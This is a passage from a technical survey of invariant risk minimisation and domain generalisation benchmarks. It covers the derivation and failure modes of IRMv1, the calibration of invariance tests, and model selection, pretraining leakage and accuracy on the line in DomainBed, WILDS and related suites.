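1. **Turn the constraint into a penalty.** They add a term for how far w is from optimal in each environment. With a linear classifier and squared error, the optimum in environment e is wₑ = 𝔼ₑ[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹𝔼ₑ[ΦY], which suggests the penalty ‖w − wₑ‖².
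2. **Remove the matrix inverse.** That penalty behaves badly. Suppose the representation is (X₁, cX₂), where X₂ is the spurious feature. As c shrinks towards zero, the optimal weight on cX₂ grows without limit to compensate, so the penalty jumps at c = 0, the solution they want. They use ‖𝔼ₑ[ΦΦᵀ]w − 𝔼ₑ[ΦY]‖² in its place, which is zero for the same classifiers and changes smoothly.
3. **Fix the classifier.** Shrinking Φ and enlarging w by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but drives the penalty to zero. Fixing w closes this loophole.
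4. **Reduce it to one number.** For linear predictors, a single fixed weight of 1 is enough, and the penalty becomes the squared derivative of the risk with respect to that weight.

The result, called IRMv1, is

minimise Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ · [d/dw Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1]² },

where Φ(X) is now the prediction itself and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error in any environment.

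In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues reported that a network trained this way reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment of Colored MNIST, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and 75% for a classifier that used shape perfectly. This was early evidence that a network could learn to ignore a correlation that can reverse. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that they tried many random training settings for IRMv1 and kept the one with the best worst-case accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. This selection is impossible when the test environment is unseen. When the paper reran the task with 100 random settings and squared error, IRMv1 usually beat ordinary training by a wide margin. However, choosing the setting from the training environments alone gave a model with a higher test loss than a constant prediction.

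### A non-invariant predictor with zero penalty

With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when 𝔼ₑ[(f(X) − Y)·f(X)] = 0. Calibration in every environment implies this, but the converse is false, because errors at one score can cancel errors at another. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* builds a counterexample from the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with labels coded as +1 and −1. In this version, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, and colour disagrees with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other.

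By symmetry, two numbers describe the predictor. Let it predict a when shape and colour both indicate +1, and b when shape indicates +1 and colour −1, with the signs reversed in the mirror-image cases. The zero-penalty condition is then

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² − (0.9 − β)a + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² − (β − 0.1)b = 0.

The left side is linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies the equation in two environments satisfies it in all of them. Collecting the terms that contain β gives

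(a − b)(1 − 0.8(a + b)) = 0.

If a = b, the predictor ignores colour, and the remaining terms give a = 0 (a constant) or a = 0.8 (the best prediction from shape). Two other solutions have a + b = 1.25, with a = 0.956 and b = 0.294 or the reverse, and these predictors depend on colour. IRMv1 with a large λ selects the first of these two over the shape-only predictor because it has a lower training loss.

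| Predictor | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero penalty, uses colour | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalised predictor relies on colour more than the ordinarily trained one and does worse in the test environment. Adding training environments with β below 0.28 does not change which predictor is chosen. A calibration check would reveal the difference, but accuracy would not, because all three informative predictors still classify by shape and are right 90% of the time in every environment. When shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1, the zero-penalty predictor outputs 0.294, while the average label is 0.385 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other.

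The failure is milder in real networks. On images coloured according to the same probabilities, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose adding the V-REx penalty to IRMv1. The colour-dependent predictor has a different loss in each environment and the shape-only predictor does not, so the V-REx penalty removes the unwanted solutions. They prove that this works for all two-bit problems in which the reliability of shape is fixed. It works because label noise is then the same in every environment. If the noise or the mix of easy and hard cases differs between environments, V-REx also penalises a predictor that uses only causes.

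Requiring equal risk across environments can also favour the better of two invariant predictors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example in which Y has the same distribution given X₁ in every environment, and also given X₂. The loss from X₁ is always 0.47, while the loss from X₂ varies between 0.455 and 0.5. If X₂ does better in the training environments, IRM selects X₂ and has a worst-case loss of 0.5 instead of 0.47.

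### Too few environments

A representation made entirely of spurious features can pass even an exact test of equal conditional means. Suppose that two such features average 1 and 3 when the label is +1, and −1 and −3 when it is −1. In a second environment, they average 3 and 1 for the label +1, and −3 and −1 for the label −1. Either feature alone fails the test because its conditional means change between environments, but their sum averages 4 for one label and −4 for the other in both. If each feature has independent noise of variance 1 and the labels are equally common, the sum satisfies all the conditions in the first table. A classifier based on it is wrong 0.2% of the time in these two environments, but 99.8% of the time in an environment where both correlations reverse.

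*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) generalises this. In its model, the label determines the averages of two groups of Gaussian features, and the input is a mixture of both. The first group has the same distribution in every environment, while the second group's distribution varies. If the mixture is linear, then apart from degenerate cases the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the varying features exactly when there are more training environments than varying dimensions. With as many environments as varying dimensions or fewer, some combination of the varying features has the same optimal classifier in every training environment, and adding it to the stable features lowers the training risk. In the example, a third environment with averages of 2 and 1 would show that the sum is not invariant.

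Nobody can count the spurious dimensions of an X-ray, but a dataset from two or three hospitals is unlikely to have more environments than spurious dimensions. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 features, four direct causes and five environments, a linear version of IRMv1 selected four features each time, none of which was a cause.

For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant and is not. It uses only the stable features for inputs whose varying features lie near the averages seen in training, and all the features for other inputs. With d varying dimensions, noise of variance 1 and a parameter ε > 1 that sets the size of the region counted as "near", it differs from the ideal predictor on at most a fraction

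exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

of the training data. For d = 200 and ε = 2, that is one example in about 70 billion, and the IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction. In an environment whose averages are far enough from all those seen in training, nearly every input falls outside the region, and the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

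This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Even so, an evaluator could not distinguish it from the ideal predictor using any realistic amount of held-out data from the training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that their results extend to V-REx and similar objectives.

Two environments that differ in a very regular way can be enough to identify all the truly invariant predictors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proves this for any two environments with different values of β in the two-bit problem. It also proves this for almost any two environments when the inputs and labels have finitely many values and every probability is an analytic function of the environment's parameters, meaning that the function's values in a small region determine its values everywhere. If the probabilities are only continuous in those parameters,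 even infinitely many training environments may not be enough.

### Recoding the representation

If the target has two causes, A and B, the representations (A, B) and (A + B, A − B) carry the same information, because each can be computed from the other. Patel proves that the test of Y ⊥ E | Φ(X) depends only on that information, so an invertible recoding never changes its result. The same argument applies to equal conditional means and to the two conditions on the distribution of the features. Equal risk and calibration depend only on the final predictions, which stay the same if the classifier first undoes the recoding.

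None of these tests can therefore show that a representation has separated the causal variables, so checking for separation requires different metrics. A network that mixes the state of the lung, the patient's age and the severity of the disease across a thousand features could get exactly the same result as one with a separate feature for each.

A recoding that loses information can change the result of an invariance test in either direction. Dropping the chest drain from a representation that also encodes the edge of the lung can make the representation pass, and dropping one of two causes can make it fail.

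Tests that restrict the classifier do depend on how the representation encodes information. A linear classifier may fit the same information well in one encoding and badly in another, so its optimal weights may agree across environments for the first and differ for the second. Arjovsky and colleagues note that, in an extreme case, a representation that is zero for every input has an IRMv1 penalty of zero even if the mean of Y changes between environments. They rely on the training loss to rule out this representation.

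### False rejections and missed effects

So far the distributions have been known exactly. With samples, no representation has exactly equal conditional means across environments, so we need to know how large a difference chance could produce. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that small errors can upset an exact requirement. In its example with three two-bit environments, IRM's linear form correctly finds the shape-only predictor, but changing the probabilities by at most 0.005, as sampling might, leaves the constant predictor as the only solution.

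A statistical test allows for chance, but only if its false-rejection rate is what it claims to be. Patel measured this by applying several tests to the true direct causes of Y in simulated data, where every rejection is an error. Each run had 2,000 samples, ten features and five environments, and the nominal rate was 0.05. Two natural designs did badly:

- **Comparing cases with similar predictions.** This test fits one regression to the pooled data, groups cases by their predicted value and compares the errors across environments within each group. It rejected the true causes in 49.3% of runs with a linear mechanism. Two cases can have the same predicted value but very different features, so the groups still mix cases from different parts of the data, where the regression makes different errors.
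- **Comparing what two regressions leave over.** Known as the generalised covariance measure, this test predicts both Y and the environment from the features, and checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. It rejected the true causes in every run with a linear mechanism, and in at least 97.3% of runs with each of two non-linear ones. The interventions were strong enough for the features to reveal the environment almost perfectly, which made the second regression unreliable. Weakening its regularisation reduced the rate only to 13.3%.

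Patel's chosen design uses a more flexible regression, groups cases by the features themselves, and shuffles the environment labels within each group to see how large a difference chance would produce. Its false-rejection rates for the same three mechanisms were 0.067, 0.060 and 0.087. With 150 runs, the first two are compatible with 0.05 and the third is probably a little high.

The improvement made the test less likely to detect effects of Y. When Patel added one effect to the full set of causes, the chosen test detected the problem in only 28% of runs, against 86% for the same regression without grouping. Patel accepts this because his procedure starts with small subsets and reaches the true causes before any larger set that contains them. An evaluator with a single learned representation can't rely on that ordering, and a network is likely to learn a mixture of causes and effects. Passing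 such a test is weak evidence unless the evaluator has also checked, on simulated or edited data, how often the test detects a spurious feature of realistic strength.

All of these tests depend on overlap between environments. If patients with some combination of features appear in only one hospital, the data can't show whether their outcomes would be the same in another. Environments that differ greatly are the most informative about causes, but they overlap least. Patel's attempts to build a benchmark with real data failed because the tests lost their calibration. One simple precaution is to train a classifier to predict the environment from Φ(X). If it is nearly always right, there are few comparable cases across environments, and an invariance test is hard to interpret whether or not it rejects invariance.

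### Sample size and computation

Finding an invariant representation takes more data than testing a given one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate how much for a linear model with Gaussian noise. Let the data have d dimensions, of which k carry the stable information, and let γ measure how much the spurious features shift between environments. The number of samples needed from each environment is proportional to

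k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²).

In the worst case, no method succeeds with far fewer. Halving γ quadruples the requirement, and if the relation between the spurious features and the label does not vary, no amount of data is enough. The requirement also depends on k(d − k), which is 64 for 20 dimensions with 4 stable ones and 5,020 for 512 dimensions with 10 stable ones.

The formula also requires the environments to shift every spurious direction. That takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions and the same number that Rosenfeld and colleagues give.

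Finding an invariant representation can be computationally hard even when the data are sufficient. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds the single stable direction from a manageable number of samples, but any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve another search problem that they assume to be hard. Their conclusion depends on this assumption, which they do not derive from established results. In their simulations with 20 features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. If a training method fails to find an invariant representation, that is therefore poor evidence that none exists.

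Zhou and colleagues also suggest a check to run before blaming the method. They compute each learned feature's correlation with Y in every environment, take the difference between the highest and lowest, and report the median over all features. A low value suggests that the environments are too alike. On Colored MNIST, the measure rose from 0.12 to 0.45 between a low-diversity and a high-diversity setting, while the worst-group accuracy of IRM (its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst) rose from 61% to 84%. But ordinary training improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%, so much of the gain may come from an easier task. The median can also be misleading, because it stays low if only a few features are spurious, however strongly those few vary.

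## Running a domain generalisation benchmark

To run a domain generalisation benchmark, researchers train a model on some environments and count its errors in another that it has not seen. This count is easy to obtain and simpler than what an invariance test measures, but it depends on how the researchers picked one model from the many they trained, and on what the model had learned before the benchmark began.

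### What counts as an environment

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) combined seven image collections into a test suite called DomainBed. In one of them, PACS, each environment is a style (photos, paintings, cartoons or sketches), and all four contain the same seven classes. A model might train on the first three styles and then classify the sketches. In another, Terra Incognita, each environment is a place where cameras photographed wild animals. The suite also includes Colored MNIST.

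Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that some of these tasks were realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) takes its environments from practical applications. One of its ten datasets, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Koh and colleagues included only datasets in which the change of environment clearly lowers accuracy, and left out others in which it made little difference, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how often a new environment lowers accuracy.

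In NICO++, the environments are the objects' surroundings. The public part has 88,866 images of 60 classes in six contexts: autumn, rock, dim, grass, outdoor and water. An evaluator can train on four contexts and test on the other two, such as dim and grass. A classifier that recognises objects partly by their usual background should lose accuracy on the test contexts.

### The protocol

DomainBed's procedure is typical:

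1. Set aside one environment for testing.
2. Split the data from each remaining environment, using 80% for training and 20% for validation.
3. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty) and train a network with each.
4. Choose one of the 20 by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Measure the chosen network's accuracy in the test environment.
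6. Repeat with every other environment as the test environment.
7. Repeat everything three times with new random choices, and report the mean and its standard error.

The 2021 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* applied this to fourteen training methods, which required training 58,000 networks. On PACS, ordinary training (ERM) scored 84.7% on paintings, 80.8% on cartoons, 97.2% on photos and 79.3% on sketches. The average was 85.5%, with a standard error of 0.2 points that reflects only the randomness of training and tuning. If the four styles were a random sample of all styles, the standard error of the average would be about 4 points. Comparing two methods on the same four styles is more precise, because a hard style lowers both scores.

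An average can also hide a failure in one environment. Koh and colleagues describe a model that classifies land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa.

Colored MNIST shows how misleading average accuracy can be. DomainBed holds out each of the dataset's three environments in turn. When the environment with reversed colours is used for training, colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training data, so the best rule is to follow shape, which is right 75% of the time in the held-out environment. When the reversed environment is held out, the best rule in training is to follow colour, which is right 10% of the time in the test. The three results average 53%, close to the 51.5% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ERM, but also close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Worst-environment accuracy separates these results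 from guessing, since it is 10% here and would be about 50% for guessing.

### Choosing the model

Machine learning researchers usually choose hyperparameters on held-out data that resemble the test data. They have no such data in domain generalisation, and each substitute depends on an assumption about the test environment.

- **Validation data from the training environments.** The evaluator picks the network with the highest accuracy on the 20% splits. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
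- **A held-out training environment.** The evaluator leaves out each training environment in turn, trains on the others, and picks the hyperparameters with the best average accuracy on the environments left out. A final network then trains on all of them. This assumes that the training and test environments come from a common population.
- **Data from the test environment.** The evaluator picks the network that does best on a sample from the test environment.

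Choosing hyperparameters on a sample from the test environment leaks information about which correlations hold there, even if the final score comes from different examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report results obtained this way but do not consider them a valid benchmark. They ask researchers who report such results to label them clearly and to limit access to the test data. They also argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters.

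Their results depend on the choice. CORAL was the best method on average under all three rules. It trains features to have the same means and covariances in every environment.

| Data used for selection | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | CORAL, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 51.5% | 52.0% | 66.6% | 67.5% |
| Held-out training environment | 36.7% | 40.3% | 63.2% | 65.0% |
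| Test environment | 57.8% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 69.2% |

IRM beats ordinary training on Colored MNIST by 10 points when the evaluator chooses hyperparameters using test data. The advantage almost disappears when the evaluator chooses them using only the training environments. IRM can learn to ignore colour, but the hyperparameters that make it do so don't perform better on the training environments.

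The 36.7% looks odd, since holding out an environment seems closer to the real task. A likely explanation is that DomainBed's Colored MNIST leaves only two training environments. If one of them has reversed colours, a network trained on either learns its colour code and does very badly on the other. A network that has learned almost nothing scores higher, at 50%, so selection would favour hyperparameters that prevent learning. Accuracy would then be 50% on two of the three test environments and 10% on the reversed one, an average of 36.7%.

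WILDS sets aside environments for model selection. In Camelyon17, three hospitals supply the training data, one the validation data and one the test data. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) found essentially no correlation between accuracy in the validation hospital and accuracy in the test hospital. On a variant of Colored MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.98, depending on the training method. A validation environment is useful only if it differs from the training data in much the same way as the test environment does.

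Information from test data can also leak indirectly, for example if researchers narrow the range of hyperparameters after seeing earlier test results. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recommend testing each trained network in several environments, because it is harder to tune one network to all of them. They measured the possible leak as the gain in accuracy from selecting on test data. With three test environments instead of one, this gain fell from 0.82 to 0.53 points on one half of DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles, and from 0.49 to 0.10 points on one half of NICO++.

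### ERM against specialised methods

DomainBed became known for finding little or no advantage for specialised methods over ERM. In 2020 ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, and the best of eight specialised methods averaged 67.2%. In the 2021 version, none of the thirteen competitors improved on ERM by a statistically significant margin. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but their table shows CORAL ahead by 1.8 points when models are selected using a held-out training environment.

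The result is not very surprising, because most of these methods add a penalty to ERM, and tuning can make the penalty negligible. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, more than any specialised method did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that better accuracy in the training environments was the main reason for better accuracy elsewhere, a pattern researchers later named accuracy on the line. *Finding Lost Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that the methods differ mainly in how strongly they limit a model's complexity, and that model selection matters at least as much as how they limit it.

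Later methods have done better. When Yu and colleagues compared ten methods on five datasets, SWAD ranked first with 72.9%, against 69.6% for ERM, and it still ranked first when they changed the protocol. SWAD looks for solutions whose error changes little when the network's weights change slightly, not for invariance across environments, so its success isn't evidence that invariance penalties work.

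Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks for MMDG-Bench, a benchmark for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. That fits sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but not the diagnosis of motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. The results better support their finding that no method is best on every task. The best method on kitchen videos with sound, which scored 64.9% against 59.8% for ERM, came last in fault diagnosis.

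Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a different benchmark, also called *MMDG-Bench*. They report consistent gains from adding domain generalisation methods to a system that combines several inputs, but much of the improvement over earlier work seems to come from how the system combines them. On each of their two action-recognition datasets, the best variant beat the best plain-ERM variant by at most 0.7 points with convolutional networks and 2.7 points with transformers.

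### Leakage through pretraining

Most image benchmarks start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. If the test environment also consists of photos, the network's pretraining already included similar labelled images, so the environment is new only relative to the benchmark's own training data.

Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this by training the same pretrained network in two ways. Linear probing trains only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged, while fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. If accuracy in the test environment came mainly from what the network learned in the training environments, fine-tuning should give higher accuracy. Besides PACS, the table includes Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles.

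| Test environment | Pretraining | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photos | ImageNet with labels | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | ImageNet with labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, photos | ImageNet with labels | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, average | ImageNet with labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Office-Home, average | ImageNet without labels | 43.4% | 57.3% |

Linear probing matches or beats fine-tuning on photos but does far worse on sketches, which look least like ImageNet. Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining with labels leaks information about some test environments. They recommend starting from random weights, or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels. The choice affects how methods rank. RSC, one of the methods, rose from seventh place to second when they followed their recommendations.

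The evidence for leakage is suggestive but indirect. Fine-tuning can also damage features that already work well, which would produce the same pattern on photos. Self-supervised features may simply need more adjustment before a linear classifier can use them, so the last row does not prove that the leakage is gone. Yu and colleagues also compared the rankings of methods with those obtained from networks trained from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.26 for pretraining with labels and about 0.6 for self-supervised pretraining. This supports their advice, though ten methods give only a rough estimate of a correlation.

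Sketches are still a reasonable test of an unfamiliar environment for models pretrained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which learned from images and captions collected from the web, where sketches and cartoons are common. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier on CLIP's unchanged features averaged 98.6% on PACS. The same kind of classifier on Yu and colleagues' ImageNet network averaged 67.3%. The CLIP network is also larger, so pretraining data may not explain the whole difference, but a new method that uses CLIP has almost no room to improve on PACS.

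Dong and colleagues tested CLIP without any training on their benchmark. One of their datasets, HAC, shows humans, animals and cartoon figures performing the same seven actions. CLIP averaged 91.1% on it, compared with 71.0% for the best method trained on the other environments and 92.8% for a network trained on the test environment. On kitchen videos, CLIP scored 33.0% and the best of the five general-purpose models they tried scored 39.7%, both below ERM's 59.8%. They conclude that web-scale pretraining helps when it covers the change between environments.

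If so, CLIP's score on cartoons does not measure generalisation to an unseen environment. A direct test would be to retrain the model on web data without sketches and cartoons and see how far its accuracy falls. Models still have room to improve on benchmarks with less familiar images. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) reports that even fine-tuned models of this kind reach only about 60% under large shifts. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) raises an ERM baseline's average over three datasets from 77.0% to 78.1%. It also warns that existing benchmarks have too few classes and examples to test models like CLIP properly.

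### Decomposing a failure

When accuracy falls in a new environment, it helps to know what changed. Environments can differ in their inputs, P(X), or in the relation between input and label, P(Y | X). A sketch of a dog looks very different from a photo of one, but the right label is the same. In Colored MNIST, the images look much the same in every environment, but the relation between colour and label changes. The NICO++ paper proposes a separate measure for each kind of change.

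Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz judged that, of DomainBed's seven datasets, only Colored MNIST changes the relation between image and label. A low score on sketches is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the network relied on a spurious feature, because the network may just never have learned to recognise objects in line drawings.

Galstyan and colleagues examine the model instead. They keep its representation fixed, fit new classifiers on top of it, and compare four error rates:

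- **A** is the model's error in the training environments.
- **B** is the lowest error in the test environments that any classifier of the same type could achieve with this representation.
- **C** is the error in the test environments of one classifier fitted to the training and test environments together.
- **D** is the model's actual error in the test environments.

The differences between them add up to D:

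| Component | Formula | Meaning of a large value |
|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | A | The model has not learned the training task |
| Test set inseparability | B − A | The representation lacks usable information about the label in the test environments |
| Training-test misalignment | C − B | The information is present, but no single classifier can use it in all environments |
| Classifier non-invariance | D − C | A classifier that works everywhere exists, but training did not find it |

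If the error rates were 5%, 12%, 15% and 30%, for instance, half of the test error would come from the choice of classifier. The calculation needs labelled test data, so researchers can use it to diagnose a model but must not use it to select one. It also assumes that each class is equally common in every environment, which is false for many real datasets.

On Camelyon17, inseparability was the largest component of the error for the networks that performed well, so their representations had lost information needed in the new hospital. Galstyan and colleagues then froze the features of a network with self-supervised ImageNet pretraining and trained only the classifier. Its test error was 7.0%, close to the 6.2% they estimated as the minimum for those features. A network trained from random weights had a test error of 28.7%, but the two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining,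 so freezing the features may account for only part of the gain. Making the representation more alike across hospitals did not help, as how well a classifier could tell the hospitals apart was unrelated to the test error.

On their variant of Colored MNIST, by contrast, most methods were wrong more than 80% of the time in an unseen environment, yet inseparability was close to zero. Every environment in this variant assigns each digit its own random colour, so colour identifies the digit perfectly within any one environment. A representation that encoded only colour would also have an inseparability near zero, because a classifier fitted to the new colours would make no mistakes. The low inseparability therefore doesn't show that the networks encoded shape but failed to use it.

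Accuracy also cannot establish whether a representation captures causal structure. A network that encodes both shape and colour but classifies by colour makes the same predictions as one that encodes only colour, so the two score the same in every environment.

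## Checking that a benchmark penalises spurious features

A benchmark can expose a model's reliance on a spurious feature only if that reliance lowers accuracy in the test environment. This depends on how far the feature's correlation with the label changes, and for Colored MNIST the required change can be calculated exactly.

### The 75% threshold

Colour agrees with the label on 85% of the pooled training images, and shape agrees on 75%. If colour agrees with the label on a share q of the test images, a colour-only classifier scores q on them and a shape-only classifier scores 75%. The benchmark therefore penalises relying on colour only if q is below 75%.

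The same calculation covers classifiers that use both features. Suppose a classifier takes colour's answer on a fraction p of the images and shape's answer on the rest:

training accuracy = 0.75 + 0.10p
test accuracy = 0.75 + (q − 0.75)p

Plotting test accuracy against training accuracy for different values of p gives a straight line with slope (q − 0.75)/0.10.

| Colour agreement in the test environment | Shape only | Colour only | Slope of the line |
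|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 85% | +1 |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | +0.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 70% | 75% | 70% | −0.5 |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | −6.5 |

At 80% the environment has changed, and the colour classifier loses 5 points between training and test while the shape classifier loses none. An evaluator who compares training and test accuracy would notice the reliance on colour, but one who ranks models by test accuracy alone would pick the model that relies on colour most.

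A test environment just below the threshold penalises reliance on colour but is not very sensitive. At 70%, a network that follows colour on a fifth of the images scores only 1 point below the shape classifier. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between the shape-only and colour-only classifiers is about 2 points, so even their 5-point gap is only just distinguishable from chance. The original test environment, at 10%, does not have this problem.

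### How much a correlation must weaken

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* requires non-causal correlations to reverse or lose enough signal, and a model with two continuous features shows why either change can be enough. Let the label Y be +1 or −1 equally often, and in training let

C = Y + noise
S = Y + noise,

where both noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. C keeps this relation everywhere. In the test environment, S becomes mY plus noise of variance v. The two features are equally informative in training, so the best classifier there takes the sign of C + S. Its test accuracy is

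G((1 + m)/√(1 + v)),

where G(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A classifier that uses C alone always scores G(1), or 84%.

| What happens to S in the test environment | Test accuracy with C + S | Test accuracy with C alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 84% |
| Signal halves (m = 0.5) | 86% | 84% |
| Signal disappears (m = 0) | 76% | 84% |
| Signal reverses (m = −1) | 50% | 84% |
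| Noise variance rises from 1 to 8 | 75% | 84% |

A benchmark can penalise the use of S without reversing the correlation. In this model, it does so once the signal in S falls below 41% of its training value, or once the noise variance of S more than triples. If the signal only halves, the benchmark still favours the model that uses S. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) calls a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still generalise well to the test data.

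### Accuracy on the line

Evaluators cannot measure m or v in most real datasets because they have no list of the spurious features. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* therefore proposes a sign they can observe. They train many models and plot each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. If the points form a rising line, the pattern is called accuracy on the line, and the paper concludes that a benchmark meeting its conditions should not show it strongly.

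The plot usually uses a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the value z at which the standard normal cumulative distribution function equals that accuracy. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This spreads out the models near 100%, where small differences in accuracy can mean large differences in skill.

A benchmark that penalises S cannot produce a perfect rising line. On such a benchmark, the classifier C + S performs better than C alone in training but worse in the test environment, so the line through these two points falls.

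This argument works only if the evaluator has trained a model like C alone. Suppose that S has no signal in the test environment (m = 0), and that every available model uses C + S, but some also add random noise, as poorly trained networks might.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C + S | 92% | 76% |
| C + S, with added noise of variance 2 | 84% | 69% |
| C + S, with added noise of variance 14 | 69% | 60% |
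| C alone | 84% | 84% |

On the probit scale, the first three models lie exactly on a rising line, yet the fourth model shows that the benchmark penalises S. A rising line is therefore a reason to doubt a benchmark only if the models differ in how much they rely on spurious features relative to other features. Training thousands of networks by ERM does not guarantee such differences, even if the architectures vary widely.

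### The opposing reading of the line

Miller and colleagues established this pattern in 2021 across many datasets, architectures and training settings. Many researchers have found it reassuring, reasoning that if models that do better in distribution also do better out of distribution, harmful spurious correlations must be rare in practice. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, lean towards the same conclusion for a different reason. They found that domain generalisation methods resist label noise better than ERM, and that this helps in synthetic experiments but not consistently on real benchmarks. They conjecture that ERM's failures due to spurious correlations may be less pronounced in practice.

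Networks could produce the same rising line by largely ignoring spurious features, or by exploiting them in test environments where the correlations still hold. Only environments where the correlations change can provide evidence that networks ignore these features, and the results there are less reassuring. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and then flipped them in the test environment. When the correlation was extreme, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Specialised methods clearly beat ERM only in these extreme cases, and still fell well short of a model trained without the added correlation.

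Networks can rely heavily on a strong shortcut, but researchers disagree about how often such shortcuts fail in real environments. The optimistic view, that they rarely fail, may be a sound guide when choosing a model for hospitals much like those in the benchmark. It gives little support to a causal claim, because a correlation that held in every hospital tested could still fail in the next one.

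### Correlations in popular benchmarks

According to Stanford HAI, the audit in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and many of them showed accuracy on the line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for seven test environments, based on 710 to 4,200 trained models per dataset. For the two accuracies, the table shows the ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the probit scale and the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models.

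| Dataset and test environment | Task | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Tumour or normal tissue | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| CivilComments, demographic groups | Toxic or non-toxic comment | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photos | Five kinds of object | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | Ten kinds of animal | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | Any abnormal finding or none | 0.85 | 0.84 |
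| PACS, sketches | Seven kinds of object | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Tumour or normal tissue | 0.80 | 0.48 |

All seven show accuracy on the line by their Pearson correlations, but their rank correlations are often much lower. This is probably because a few very poor models lie far from the rest and raise the Pearson correlation, while the order among the good models is much less consistent. In-distribution accuracy is therefore less useful for choosing between two good networks for hospital 5 than a correlation of 0.80 suggests.

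Stanford HAI reports three recommendations from the audit: preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line, not averaging results across datasets, and selecting models in a way that reflects the intended use. The first is reasonable as an initial filter, but accuracy on the line can appear on a benchmark that penalises a spurious feature, and it can be absent for reasons that have little to do with causation.

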